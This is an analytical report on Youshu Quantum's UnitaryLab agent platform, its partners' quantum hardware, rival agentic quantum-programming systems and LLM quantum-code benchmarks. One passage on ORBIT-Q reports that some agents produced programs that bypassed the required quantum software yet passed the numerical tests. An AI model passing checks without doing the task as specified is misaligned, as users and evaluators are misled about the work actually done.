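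QuantumCTek's machines are of the same superconducting type. The company helped build Zuchongzhi-3, a 105-qubit research machine, and was the only business involved, according to 中财网's *我国量子科技领域技术突破不断 量子产业关键环节有望加速落地* (2026). In June 2026 it finished the first of a new line of refrigerators meant to prepare for error-correctable machines with about a thousand qubits. If one reliable qubit took 1,000 physical ones, such a machine would provide only one reliable qubit, while the nine-dimensional problem needs 71.

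Zhongqi Wuliang, founded in 2025, uses lasers to hold individual atoms in place and stores a qubit in each. In July 2026 it showed a version of its machine in the format of a standard data-center server. The Quantum Insider's *Shanghai Startup Unveils Data Center-Ready Quantum Computer at WAIC 2026* (2026) describes the machine as a concept and notes that the company has not disclosed detailed benchmarks. The company hopes to handle meaningful commercial workloads within five years. A server-sized machine is easier to install, but customers would need its error rates to know which circuits it can run.

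### Why a coherent Ising machine can't run the circuit

QBoson builds coherent Ising machines, which work on an entirely different principle. They search for the values of many two-valued variables that minimize an energy

E = −Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ − Σ hᵢsᵢ

where each s is +1 or −1. The first sum runs over pairs of variables. A positive J lowers the energy when two variables match, a negative J lowers it when they differ, and h favors one value of a single variable. The Max-Cut problem from UnitaryLab's teaching example fits this form naturally, with a negative J for every link, so that linked points tend to end up in different groups.

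In the usual design, pulses of laser light circulate in a loop of optical fiber, one pulse for each variable. On every lap, an amplifier strengthens light in only two opposite phases, where the peaks of one wave line up with the troughs of the other. One phase represents +1 and the other −1. The machine measures a small part of each pulse, and an electronic processor uses the J values to calculate how the other pulses should influence that pulse. The machine then injects a little light to push the pulse toward one phase or the other.

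The amplification starts low and increases gradually. Ideally, the first pattern of phases to sustain itself has the lowest energy, and the pulses lock into it. The machine then reads out the phases. But the pulses can also settle into a pattern that is good but not the best, so users normally run the machine many times and keep the best result.

A user supplies the J and h values, not a sequence of gates, so the machine can't carry out a Fourier transform or the controlled rotations that Schrödingerization requires. To solve a differential equation on it, someone has to turn the equation into a minimization problem.

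A rod with its ends held at 0 and 3 degrees shows how. Take two points between the ends, with temperatures x₁ and x₂. Once the heat has settled, each is the average of its neighbors, so

2x₁ − x₂ = 0 and 2x₂ − x₁ = 3

Both equations hold exactly when

(2x₁ − x₂)² + (2x₂ − x₁ − 3)²

is zero. Now write each temperature as a two-digit binary number, which allows whole degrees from 0 to 3. Expanding the squares gives terms with at most two binary digits multiplied together. Replacing each digit with (1 + s)/2 puts them in the form the machine needs, with four variables in all.

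Of the 16 possible combinations, only the correct answer, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, gives zero. The next best are (0, 1) and (2, 3), which both give 2. In each, both temperatures are off by one degree in the same direction. On a finer grid, smooth errors like these raise the energy even less relative to other errors, so the machine can easily stop at a plausible but wrong temperature curve.

The approach also loses the storage advantage of gate-based quantum computers. A rod with 128 points and ten binary digits per temperature needs 1,280 variables, while a gate machine can store 128 temperatures as the amplitudes of seven qubits. A three-dimensional grid with 128 points per axis would need 21 million variables. Precision is also difficult because, with ten digits, the J values within a single temperature differ by a factor of up to 65,536, and the hardware has to represent the smallest accurately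 alongside the largest.

QBoson's qubit counts look large next to those of gate machines, but its "computing qubits" are variables in an optimization problem. In 每经网's interview *对话玻色量子副总裁陈亮* (2026), the company's vice-president, Chen Liang, described successive machines with 100, 550 and 1,000 of them, and a model that supports up to 3,000 in an overclocked mode. The machines run continuously at room temperature, which is a practical advantage over superconducting computers, and customers can use them through cloud services.

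Users turn their problem into a mathematical expression and submit it from Python. For a differential equation, this means choosing the grid, the number of digits and the function to minimize, and an agent could help with all of it. Chen named robot movement, alloy design, drug development and weather as QBoson's main fields. Some of this work involves training AI models, and some involves searching an enormous number of combinations, as with alloys of five or more metals. Such searches suit the hardware much better than simulating fluid flow does.

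The special-purpose machine in Youshu Quantum's fluid-mechanics case was probably a coherent Ising machine, given the partnership. If so, the result is evidence for a separate optimization method and doesn't show how well Schrödingerization works on quantum hardware. To judge that method, engineers would need to compare its accuracy and total time, including the time spent preparing the J values, with those of a standard fluid solver.

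The table summarizes the partners' hardware.

| Partner | Type of machine | Reported size | Can run Schrödingerization circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuantumCTek | Superconducting gates | 105 qubits for Zuchongzhi-3; the machine used with Youshu Quantum is not identified | Yes, if short enough |
| QBoson | Coherent Ising machine | 1,000 variables, up to 3,000 when overclocked | No |
| Zhongqi Wuliang | Neutral atoms | No detailed benchmarks disclosed | In principle |

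### Pilot projects

Youshu Quantum aims its products at universities, quantum hardware makers, and industries such as finance, car manufacturing, life sciences, aerospace and telecommunications. In September 2026 it signed agreements with the Bank of Shanghai, a quantum meteorology research center in Hefei, the drug maker Changchun GeneScience, Shanghai Normal University, Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications, and the technology company Zanqi (赞奇科技). 投资界 says the company's commercial work has reached the stage of testing in practical settings.

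Such an agreement shows that an organization found the product interesting enough to try. 投资界 doesn't report who pays for the projects, which problems they cover or what would count as success. It also gives no results, but two months would be a short time to produce any.

Each field has a clear standard of comparison. Banks already price options by random sampling, so a useful pilot would price the same contracts to the same accuracy with both random sampling and the quantum method, and record the total cost. A weather center would first have to choose a part of its forecast that a linear equation describes well, because the atmosphere as a whole is nonlinear. Drug development covers so many kinds of calculation that nobody can judge a pilot without knowing which one it involves.

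The platform could be useful in a pilot even without a quantum speedup. An engineer who describes a problem in plain language and gets a correct solution from a simulator within minutes may save days of programming. But that saving comes from the agent, and an agent that called an ordinary equation solver would probably save as much time and calculate the answer faster. A fair trial should therefore compare UnitaryLab with such an agent as well as with an engineer working by hand.

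More scientists can try the tools through 书生·端砚, the Shanghai research platform that includes the company's quantum-skills files. The link's value as evidence depends on how often scientists use the tools there. 钛媒体 lists a connection to an outside research-agent platform among the company's achievements but gives no usage figures.

### UnitaryClass

Teaching is the most convincing current use, because small circuits with known answers are what students need. UnitaryClass, launched on 28 November 2026, provides an online programming environment with courses on basic quantum theory, circuit drawing and applications. Teachers can rearrange the courses, use prepared videos, lesson plans and exercises, and track their students' progress.

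Students first test their code on a simulator and can then send the same code to a Chinese quantum computer, 梁 reported. A student who runs the two-gate entangling circuit on both can directly see the effect of the noise that makes hardware unsuitable for large differential equations.

梁 also reported that UnitaryClass had partnerships with more than ten universities at its launch. The article doesn't name the universities or give the number of students, the number of jobs sent to quantum machines or the price. A partnership could be anything from a course that hundreds of students take to a trial account for a single lecturer.

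At the same forum, six universities in Chongqing signed an agreement with Youshu Quantum and the Chongqing Institute of Artificial Intelligence to train specialists in quantum computing. Jin heads the institute, so the agreement came at least partly from the founders' academic network. University companies commonly find their first customers this way, but the agreement is weaker evidence of demand than a purchase by a university with no such ties.

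Neither 投资界 nor 梁 quotes a customer, lecturer or student who has used the products. Reports from people with no connection to the company would be more informative than further agreements, especially if they included failed attempts. Such reports are possible now that version 2.5 is in public beta and users no longer have to be partners to try the platform.

### Investment

The venture capital firms 元禾原点 and 东方富海 led Youshu Quantum's seed round in June 2026. In August, the company raised tens of millions of yuan from its earlier investors and three new ones, 深创投, 小苗朗程 and 启高资本. 云启资本 and 嘉铭浩春 joined in the November round. The company didn't disclose how much that round raised, according to 智通财经's *酉术量子完成天使轮融资 聚焦量子科学计算平台* (2026).

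Investors may have seen private demonstrations, customer contracts and test results, so their decisions are partly based on information that outsiders lack. Returning investors have had longer to watch the company, and 菡源资产 took part in all three rounds. But venture investors buy shares for what a company might be worth in several years, and they expect many of their companies to fail. They can reasonably back a quantum software company without believing that its product outperforms ordinary software today.

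China's government has made quantum technology a priority, and 投资界 counts 47 investments in 35 Chinese quantum companies in the first half of 2026, already more deals than in all of 2025. The disclosed total was 6.24 billion yuan, or about 130 million per deal, although a few very large rounds probably raise that average. Youshu Quantum's August round was modest by comparison. Still, the company raised money three times in five months, which might have been harder in a less fashionable field.

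According to 钛媒体, the company will use the money from its November round to develop algorithms, UnitaryLab and UnitarySpark, improve its agents, adapt its software to quantum hardware, and find customers in research and industry. The hardware work could produce the missing evidence, and a seven-qubit test with published counts would probably cost far less than any of these rounds raised.

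## Other systems that write quantum programs from plain language

Youshu Quantum described UnitaryLab 2.0 as the world's first agent-driven quantum computing platform, and Kong reported the phrase without defining it. It could mean the first use of agents in quantum computing, the first commercial product of this kind, the first system to cover everything from request to result, or the first to do so for PDEs. Only a system that predates 15 May 2026 could disprove any of these claims. Later systems are still useful to examine because some of their developers have published their agents' errors.

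Well before May, an Oxford-led team had built k-agents, a group of agents that run experiments on superconducting qubits, which need frequent recalibration. The agents broke each procedure into steps, turned written instructions into code, and used the measurements to decide what to do next. According to the University of Oxford, they calibrated qubits and created entangled states about as well as expert researchers. *El Agente Cuántico* (Gustin, Mantilla Calderón and colleagues, 2026) cites k-agents among earlier work in a version dated 9 March.

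Quantum Vibecoding's *Methodology* describes how one person produced more than 100 quantum experiments in about 48 hours by explaining them to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming agent. The agent wrote the code, submitted it to quantum machines, fetched the results and did the statistics. The person wrote no code by hand, but decided what to investigate and when to doubt a result. All the measurements in one Quantum Vibecoding post are dated 10 February 2026, three months before UnitaryLab 2.0.

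### El Agente Cuántico

El Agente Cuántico, from Alán Aspuru-Guzik's group at the University of Toronto, first appeared in December 2025. It simulates quantum systems such as molecules and magnets, and its developers have documented it far more thoroughly than Youshu Quantum has documented UnitaryLab.

A central agent divides the requested work among six expert agents, each responsible for one software package. CUDA-Q, PennyLane, Qiskit and Tequila handle quantum circuits and algorithms, QuTiP systems that exchange energy with their surroundings, and TeNPy large systems in compressed form. The central agent decides during the run which packages to use and how to pass data between them.

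El Agente Cuántico's experts start with very few instructions. They search the web for the package's documentation, write Python code, run it and revise it. The team gave them few ready-made tools, reasoning that fixed workflows tend to break when a question is unusual. UnitaryLab's published skills instead set a reading order and supply programs that the company has already written. El Agente Cuántico should therefore cope better with new software versions, but it depends on documentation written by others. Gustin and colleagues found that the agent needed little trial and error when examples were clear and consistent, but made extra attempts when they were ambiguous. The errors in UnitaryLab's documentation would probably slow such an agent down.

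The team gave the system thirteen tasks. The easiest was the two-gate entangling circuit, with 4,096 simulated measurements in each of two bases. Harder ones included modeling the flow of energy through a light-harvesting complex at two temperatures and testing an error-correcting code with three million simulated runs at each of three sizes. In another task, the agent estimated that calculating the energy of a water molecule on a future quantum computer would take 290 reliable qubits and about 112 million Toffoli gates (a standard three-qubit operation). A laptop can calculate that energy exactly in the simplified model the prompt specified, because the model has only 441 possible electron arrangements.

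All thirteen tasks ran on ordinary computers. Quantum machines belong to the next stage of the team's roadmap.

The agent could compare its results with reference values where they existed. It checked the hydrogen molecule's energy against exact values at a range of bond lengths. It also estimated that a chain of qubits changes phase when a parameter reaches 0.236π, close to the theoretical 0.25π. People then checked the answers, and the paper marks all thirteen as correct.

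To test reliability, Gustin and colleagues ran five of the tasks ten times each, with no memory between runs. Five postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, one per task, graded the runs out of 100 for correctness, validation and clarity.

| Task | Average score | Why runs lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of the hydrogen molecule | 100 | No points lost |
| Entangled pair of qubits | 98 | One plot had a missing label and overlapping text |
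| Chain of ten interacting qubits | 98 | Two runs started from the wrong kind of random state |
| Qubit losing energy to its surroundings | 97 | One run calculated the wrong quantity |
| Energy flow in the light-harvesting complex | 100 | No points lost |

These results are good, though the scoring is generous, since the run that calculated the wrong quantity still received 70 points. Of the 50 runs, 47 calculated what the prompt specified. Even ten successes out of ten don't prove that a system is always right, because one with a true success rate of 74% would achieve that about one time in 20.

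The prompts also typically named the manual to read and specified the equations, the parameters and the plots to produce. No prompt posed a problem as loosely described as a cooling engine block, so the scores give little evidence of how well the system turns a practical problem into an equation.

### Mistakes in the verified examples

At least two of the thirteen answers that the team marked as correct contain mistakes. One is for the noisy entangled pair, where the prompt asked for noise on both qubits after the controlled-NOT and nowhere else. Suppose this noise replaces each qubit's state with a random one with probability p. The correlation then survives only if neither qubit is replaced, so it falls to (1 − p)², or 0.81 for p = 0.1, in both measurement bases. But in the agent's results, the correlation fell two to three times faster in one basis. The agent attributed this to noise on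 the extra Hadamard gates for that measurement, which accounts for its numbers but means that it simulated a different experiment from the one in the prompt.

The other mistake is in how the agent interpreted its results for a chain of ten qubits that receives regular magnetic kicks. The agent found that every qubit's average magnetization stayed below 0.09, and concluded that the kicks had scrambled the system and that it was deep in a chaotic regime. However, the prompt specified a random starting state, in which these averages are typically about 0.03 before any kicks. Applying any fixed sequence of gates to a random state produces another random state, so the plot would have looked much the same without the kicks. The chain is also a standard exactly solvable model, which becomes chaotic only with an additional magnetic field in another direction.

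A third answer was incomplete, but the agent reported the problem. The task was to design pulses that move a three-level system from level 1 to level 3 while keeping level 2 as empty as possible. The pulses moved the system to level 3 almost perfectly, but the probability of being in level 2 rose to 83% on the way. The agent explained that the algorithm named in the prompt, in its standard form, optimizes only the final state. Users can act on that warning, whereas the confident account of chaos would mislead anyone who didn't know the model.

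Specialists checked these answers and still missed the mistakes, which UnitaryLab's intended users would be much less likely to catch.

### Pasqal's agent

Pasqal tested its agent on real quantum computers. Dalyac, Dauphin and colleagues described the system and its three tests on 28 July 2026 in *Lowering the implementation barrier of neutral-atom quantum computing with agentic workflows*. 张 reported on 24 August that the journal Nature had covered the work. Two tests began with physics papers and one with a Pasqal patent, although 张 reported that all three began with papers. Three of the four authors work at Pasqal, and the fourth, Christophe Jurczak, is managing partner of the venture capital firm Quantonation, so this is the developer's own evaluation.

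Pasqal's machines, like Zhongqi Wuliang's, use individual atoms as qubits. In these tests, a program specified the atoms' positions and a schedule for the strength and frequency of a laser that acts on all of them at once, instead of a gate circuit.

The agent consists of Claude Code, running the models Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with six skills for different stages of the work. It first writes the whole experiment into a specification file, which a researcher can inspect and correct before anything runs. It then simulates the program without noise, and again with the machine's current noise levels, before sending it to the machine. A similar file in UnitaryLab would help users by showing them which equation and boundary conditions UnitaryLab's agent had chosen.

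In the simplest test, the researchers asked the agent to reproduce a 2019 experiment on a chain of 51 atoms. They deliberately requested a pattern that Pasqal's Canadian machine can't produce, in which every third atom is excited. The agent recognized that the laser would have to drive the atoms so slowly that one full cycle would take more than 11 microseconds, while the machine's limit is six. The researchers then redirected it to a pattern with every second atom excited, which worked on a ring of 56 atoms in Canada and a ring of 96 on Pasqal's machine in Saudi Arabia. On both machines, the pattern persisted over 4.2 sites, compared with 3.9 in the original experiment. The first jobs were running in less than an hour, after three messages from the researchers. They also suggested using a ring and adding the second machine.

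The next test took 43 exchanges. A theory paper predicted three ordered patterns in a triangular grid of atoms, and the agent correctly worked out that only the one with a third of the atoms excited was comfortably within the machine's limits. But one of the two quantities it chose to measure was essentially the fraction of atoms that were excited. That fraction is one third whether the excited atoms form a regular pattern or are scattered at random, so it can't show that the pattern exists. The program ran smoothly and the data looked plausible, and the researchers caught the mistake only because they knew the physics. With the right quantity, grids of 49 and 100 atoms showed the predicted pattern at roughly half its theoretical strength.

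The patent described a way to color the points of a network with as few colors as possible so that linked points have different colors. The agent turned it into a procedure with several rounds on the quantum machine and tried it on 75 random networks of 15 to 80 points. A standard classical method needed four or five colors. The quantum procedure matched it on all ten networks of 20 points but did worse overall, needing 0.84 more colors on average across all the networks and 1.44 more on those with 80 points.

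During this test, many results appeared to give linked points the same color because the workflow had listed the atoms in one order and the measurements in another, which scrambled the labels. The agent gave a convincing physical explanation that wrongly blamed the atoms' interactions. A person found the mismatch by checking the raw data. It is the same kind of fault as swapping the control and target in a controlled-NOT.

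A second agent then screened 633 theory papers for experiments that might suit Pasqal's machines. It could classify 526 and judged 258 of them feasible. These 258 are best understood as candidates, since the judgments were rough estimates and even a feasible experiment took 43 exchanges to get right. Jurczak recommends a continuing dialogue between researcher and agent, with verification at every important step, in Quantonation's *Agentic AI and the New Pace of Quantum Application Development* (2026).

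### Announcements with less evidence

Origin Quantum linked language models to its Wukong computer shortly before UnitaryLab 2.0 appeared. On 21 April 2026, Xinhua's *China's homegrown quantum computer gains AI capabilities* reported that the superconducting machine had acquired initial AI capabilities, citing an announcement by a provincial laboratory in Anhui. According to Everhem's *The Architecture of Quantum Natural Language Interfaces*, a secondary account, the 72-qubit machine gained a knowledge model called Origin Brain and a component that connects language models to Origin's QPanda3 programming software through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models access to tools. A search found no page by Origin about the link and no test of how reliably it turns requests into correct programs.

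TensorCircuit-NG, an open-source simulation package, is advertised as "the first quantum platform that AI agents can program, test, and optimize". It provides rules and structured descriptions for coding agents, much as quantum-skills does. Its website dates this work only to 2024–2026, which is too vague to show that it was first. The claim is also too broad, because agents can program almost any package with readable documentation, as El Agente Cuántico does with six. The website's benchmarks measure simulation speed, not how often agents write correct programs. Its 600-qubit example is a one-dimensional chain, which suits simulators that compress the quantum state.

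China Mobile Cloud released AutoLab for Quantum, an agent for universities and research teams, on 7 September 2026, according to 第一财经's *移动云推出量子科研智能体* (2026). Users describe an experiment in ordinary language. The agent can build and draw circuits, simulate noise, run optimization and search algorithms, train quantum neural networks, design control pulses, and find and reproduce published experiments. The announcement doesn't mention a quantum machine or a success rate.

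Classiq, a quantum software company in Tel Aviv, has added an agent to its compiler. Claw Times reports that the agent builds programs within Classiq's own modeling system instead of writing free-form code, so that they compile and stay within hardware limits. A Classiq director said on a podcast from the consulting firm Protiviti that the company's Claude-based assistant can turn an academic paper into a working program in minutes. The compiler should prevent many crashes, but it wouldn't have stopped Pasqal's agent from measuring the wrong quantity.

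Haiqu's AgenticOS, a newer product, leaves more of the judgment to people. It coordinates specialized agents while researchers keep control of the assumptions, validation and experimental decisions, as Sandle (2026) reported in October in *Can teams of AI agents make quantum research more reliable?* Kipu Quantum's Tinkuq, also newer, first assesses whether a problem needs quantum computing, according to Quantonation.

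### Which versions of the claim hold up

The table compares the main systems in order of date, with TensorCircuit-NG last because its date is so vague.

| System | Date | Problems | Backend | Public code or data | Published evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Agente Cuántico | December 2025 | Quantum physics and chemistry | Simulators | Data and full session logs | 13 examples; 50 graded runs |
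| Quantum Vibecoding | February 2026 | Various quantum experiments | Quantum machines | Raw measurements | Experiment reports; no success rate found |
| Origin Wukong's language link | April 2026 | General | 72-qubit superconducting machine | None found | None found |
| UnitaryLab 2.0 | May 2026 | Mainly PDEs | Simulators; partners' quantum machines | Skill files; compiled simulator | None found for the agents |
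| Pasqal's agent | July 2026 | Quantum physics and optimization | Two neutral-atom machines | Open-source programming library | Three tests, with failures described |
| AutoLab for Quantum | September 2026 | Circuits, algorithms and pulses | Simulators | None found | None found |
| TensorCircuit-NG | 2024–2026 | Circuits, physics and machine learning | Simulators and quantum machines | Open source | Simulator speed; none found for agents |

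UnitaryLab 2.0 was not the first agent for quantum computing. K-agents, El Agente Cuántico and Quantum Vibecoding all came earlier.

UnitaryLab 2.0 also wasn't the first to go from a plain-language request to results from a quantum machine. Quantum Vibecoding's agent did that in February. Youshu Quantum's platform may differ by also choosing the algorithm and the backend for people with no quantum training, but the company hasn't published any evidence of how well the platform does this.

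The claim that UnitaryLab 2.0 is the first commercial product of its kind is uncertain. Origin's link came 24 days earlier, but a laboratory announced it as an "initial" capability, so customers may not have been able to buy it. Classiq's agent is a better candidate for an earlier commercial product because Classiq sells its software, but a search didn't establish whether the agent launched before 15 May.

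The narrowest reading of the claim holds, since none of the earlier systems specialized in PDEs and a search found no older agent platform that did. But Schrödinger's equation for the electrons in a hydrogen molecule is itself a PDE, and El Agente Cuántico had already calculated that molecule's energy. The claim therefore has to refer to equations from outside quantum physics, such as those for heat, waves and option prices.

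Being first in that area may not give UnitaryLab much of an advantage for long. Pasqal's agent turned published papers into experiments on a quantum machine, and someone could give a similar agent Hu and colleagues' paper on Schrödingerization circuits. With its ready-made library, UnitaryLab should make fewer mistakes than an agent that starts from the paper, but confirming this would require testing both on the same equations.

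## How often language models get quantum programs right

A search found no published test of that kind, but researchers have tried language models on hundreds of other quantum programming tasks with known answers. *Qiskit HumanEval* (2024) introduced an early set of short Qiskit exercises, which now has 151 tasks. The model receives a description and the first lines of a Python function, and writes the rest. It succeeds if the function passes unit tests, which are small programs that check its output. One of the easiest tasks is to create a circuit with a given number of qubits. The test runs the function with an input of three and checks that the circuit has three qubits.

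*Revisiting Quantum Code Generation* (Novo, Bastidas-Jossa and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the early scores, which were low. General code models solved 21% to 40% of the tasks, and a model that IBM had trained further on Qiskit code solved 47%. The exact percentages fit a total of 101 tasks, so the set was probably smaller then. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 98.7% of the tasks in *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (Seefried, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. There was only one task that no model solved. However, the tasks have been public for two years, so some models may have been trained on the answers.

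A harder version of the set leaves out the import commands and the outline of the function. GPT-6 Astra again scored highest, at 63.8%. Part of the drop has little to do with quantum computing. For example, one model wrote a program in Cirq, Google's package, which the Qiskit tests couldn't evaluate.

### Pass@k

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a correct program one time and a wrong one the next. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If a model makes n attempts and c of them are correct, the usual estimate is

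pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose 3 of 10 attempts are correct. Pass@1 is 30%. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 21 of these contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

A benchmark averages pass@1 over all its tasks, so a score of 30% can mean that the model always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest. In that case, pass@5 is also 30%. The strongest models are close to this pattern. GPT-6 Astra scored 98.7% on the standard Qiskit set with either one attempt or five, and its score on the harder version rose only from 63.8% to 68.9%. Running such a model several times and keeping the most common answer would fix few of its mistakes.

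A high pass@5 also helps only if someone can tell which attempt is correct. The benchmark uses tests to do this, but a user without tests has to pick one of the five programs, so pass@1 is usually more relevant.

### Newer and harder tasks

Later benchmarks cover more than Qiskit's commands. *QuanBench* (Guo, Wang and Zhao, 2025) contains 44 tasks drawn from public code and programmers' questions. Most are complete algorithms, such as Grover's search, a quantum method for searching many possibilities. *QuanBench+* (Slim, Hamieh and colleagues, 2026) adapts 42 of these tasks to three programming packages. *Qiskit QuantumKatas* (Cruz-Benito and Faro, 2026) translates 350 of Microsoft's teaching exercises into Qiskit.

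Two benchmarks come closer to research work. In *ORBIT-Q*, Zhang and Chen (2026) gave coding agents 12 complete workflows, including one that optimizes a 512-qubit circuit. Seefried and colleagues wrote QuantumBenchEval, a set of 96 tasks they kept unpublished until they had tested the models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tested | Grading | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiskit HumanEval | 151 | 15 models | Unit tests | 98.7% |
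| Harder version | 151 | 15 models | Unit tests | 63.8% |
| QuanBench | 44 | 9 models | Measured outcomes and rules about the circuit | 38% |
| QuanBench+ | 42 in each package | 12 models | Measured outcomes | Qiskit 59.5%, Cirq 54.8%, PennyLane 42.9% |
| Qiskit QuantumKatas | 350 | 16 models | Simulated states and measurements | 83.1% |
| ORBIT-Q | 12 | 4 agent and model pairings | Numerical tests, AI review and human review | 10 of 12 |
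| QuantumBenchEval | 96 in six topics | 10 models | Task-specific tests; partly an AI judge in one topic | 4% to 94% in the five topics with pass rates |

All the scores except ORBIT-Q's are for a single attempt. Differences between rows are partly due to the age of the models. QuanBench's best models were DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the Oak Ridge tests included models released in September 2026.

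QuanBench+ uses the same tasks in all three packages, so its scores are more informative when compared across packages. The best score was 17 points lower in PennyLane than in Qiskit, so a model's performance depends heavily on how well it has learned the package. Most models will have learned UnitaryLab's package far less well than Qiskit or PennyLane.

*QuantumBench* (2025) tests knowledge of quantum science with roughly 800 multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer without producing a working circuit.

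### Faults in the grading

Faulty tests can also lower a model's score. In two topics of QuantumBenchEval, Seefried and colleagues' tests checked details that the prompts did not specify. Removing those checks raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 0% to 94% in one topic and from 1% to 93% in the other, with no change to its programs.

Seefried and colleagues found worse problems in the grader for an expanded, 117-task version of QuanBench. It defined many of its tests without running them, so a wrong program could pass. It also loaded the reference solution first, so an empty answer could inherit that solution and pass. On 17 tasks, the benchmark's own code failed to load software, which blocked even correct programs. This limited the maximum score to 100 tasks, or 85.5%, and several leading models scored almost exactly that. The researchers couldn't establish whether the same version of the grader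 produced all the earlier scores, so the QuanBench figures need rechecking.

Using a language model as judge creates other problems. *QCoder Benchmark* (2025), which uses a quantum simulator, reported a score of 78% for OpenAI's o3 and an average of 40% for programs written by people. The Oak Ridge group had a language model grade QCoder tasks instead, and no model that completed them scored above 43%. The judge once passed a correct program and failed an identical copy.

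Limits on output length can also lower scores. GPT-5 solved 60% of the standard Qiskit tasks in Novo and colleagues' test but only 47% at Oak Ridge, where 42% of its answers were empty. Nearly all the empty answers had reached the same length limit, apparently before the model had written any code.

### Which failures the tests catch

| Failure | Do the benchmarks catch it? |
|---|---|
| The code does not run | Almost always |
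| The circuit runs but computes the wrong thing | Usually, if the test compares enough of the output |
| The algorithm is a poor choice | Rarely |
| The program solves a different problem | Sometimes |
| The explanation of a correct result is wrong | Almost never |

Code that doesn't run is the easiest failure to find. One model's program tried to import a real Qiskit command from the wrong part of the package and stopped before building a circuit. Such mistakes are a minority of failures. In QuanBench+, 72% of first-attempt failures were wrong answers or faulty logic, while 12% came from missing commands or gates and 5% from syntax errors. Guo and colleagues also found that faulty logic was the most common cause of failure.

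How many wrong circuits a test catches depends on what it compares. QuanBench+ compares the probabilities of the measured outcomes using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

where P is the correct distribution and Q the model's. A program passes if D is below 0.05, which allows for random variation between runs. For the two-gate entangling circuit, the correct probabilities are 50% for 00 and 50% for 11. The faulty version with control and target swapped fails, because it never produces 11. But by a hand calculation with natural logarithms, a circuit that gives 65% and 35% has a D of 0.047 and passes. A circuit with the wrong sign on one amplitude also passes if the sign doesn't affect the measured probabilities. QuanBench's tests include separate checks for some errors of this kind.

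Benchmarks rarely test the choice of algorithm, because most tasks name one. The closest evidence comes from tasks where the model must put a problem into a form that a known algorithm can use. In Cruz-Benito and Faro's test, models passed 82% of the tasks on Simon's algorithm, a textbook method for finding a hidden pattern in a function, but only 34% of those that involved encoding a logic problem for Grover's search. In ORBIT-Q, which also measures running time, the best agent's successful programs took about 2.2 times as long as programs written by experts. All these tasks call for a quantum program, so a model gets no credit for pointing out that a laptop would be faster.

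A program can also solve a different problem from the one in the prompt. *A Protocol-Guided LLM Agent for Quantum Program Synthesis and Execution* (2026) gives the example of an incomplete cost Hamiltonian, the formula that an optimization circuit tries to minimize. In an illustration from QuantumBenchEval, the task is to select exactly two of four jobs, but a program that leaves out the penalty for breaking this rule selects all four.

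ORBIT-Q catches more of these cases because an AI model and, where necessary, a person read the code. Agents failed 18 times across five configurations and 60 attempts. In three of those failures the program solved a different problem, and in three more it bypassed the required quantum software. Some such programs had passed the numerical tests. The AI reviewer was GPT-5.5, which had also written some of the programs, so it may have missed its own mistakes.

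These prompts, like El Agente Cuántico's, are technical descriptions with a known interpretation, so the scores don't measure how often models choose the wrong equation.

Benchmarks test explanations the least. The standard prompts for the Qiskit exercises ask for only code. One QuantumBenchEval topic allots two of its ten points to scientific reasoning, but an AI judge awards them. El Agente Cuántico's mistaken explanation of chaos in a chain of qubits would have passed any test that checked only its numbers.

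### How errors accumulate

UnitaryLab 2.0 works in five stages, from choosing the equation to explaining the result. If each stage succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ = 0.774). At 90% per stage, this falls to 59%. For all five to succeed 95% of the time, each stage would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

Failures in a real system are unlikely to be independent, since an unusual problem may cause several stages to fail. The chain would succeed 95% of the time if all the failures fell on the same requests and 75% of the time if they never overlapped, so the 77% figure is close to the worst case for stages this reliable.

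One weak stage matters more than small differences among the others. If encoding the problem succeeded 34% of the time, as in the logic exercises, and each of the other four stages succeeded 95% of the time, the whole chain would succeed only 28% of the time. Newer models probably do better at encoding, but improving a circuit generator from 95% to 99% would barely help a system that often starts from the wrong equation.

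### Gains from retrieval and repair

Retrieval, which adds relevant passages from the documentation to the prompt, is one way to improve a model's programs. Novo and colleagues tried it with 15 general models on the standard Qiskit tasks. Eight improved, five got worse and two stayed the same, and no score moved by more than five points. In their preliminary trials, four passages worked best, and performance fell with ten or more, apparently because much of the extra text was irrelevant.

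Letting the models repair their programs helped much more. The researchers ran each program, gave the model the error message or failed test, and let it try again up to five times. Combined with retrieval, this raised every model's score by 7 to 27 points. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 69% to 85%, while its running time slightly more than doubled.

But the error messages came from the benchmark's tests, which contained the requirements for a correct answer. An engineer with a new problem has no such tests, so repair would mostly fix programs that crash, not programs that run but give wrong answers.

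In QuanBench+, Slim and colleagues allowed up to five repairs and told the model when its answer was wrong. GPT-5.1's score in Qiskit rose from 57% to 83%, and the number of failures across all models and packages fell from 977 to 665. Even when told an answer was wrong, the models often couldn't find the mistake. Based on the reported shares, syntax errors and missing commands fell by about 78%, but wrong answers and faulty logic fell by only about 28%.

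Written advice had a different effect in ORBIT-Q. Zhang and Chen gave an agent a checklist for writing fast programs in TensorCircuit-NG, which they also developed. The agent still solved 10 of the 12 tasks, and its programs ran no faster on average, but its estimated cost fell from $18.00 to $13.29 because it spent less time exploring. UnitaryLab's skill files contain more specific instructions and ready-made programs, so they could help more than the checklist did, but nobody has published a comparison of agents with and without these files.

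### Checks that don't require reading the circuit

A user who can't read a circuit can still test its results, or the platform can test them automatically. Suppose 77 of every 100 answers are right, and a set of checks catches 80% of the wrong ones without rejecting any right ones. About 94% of the remaining answers would then be right.

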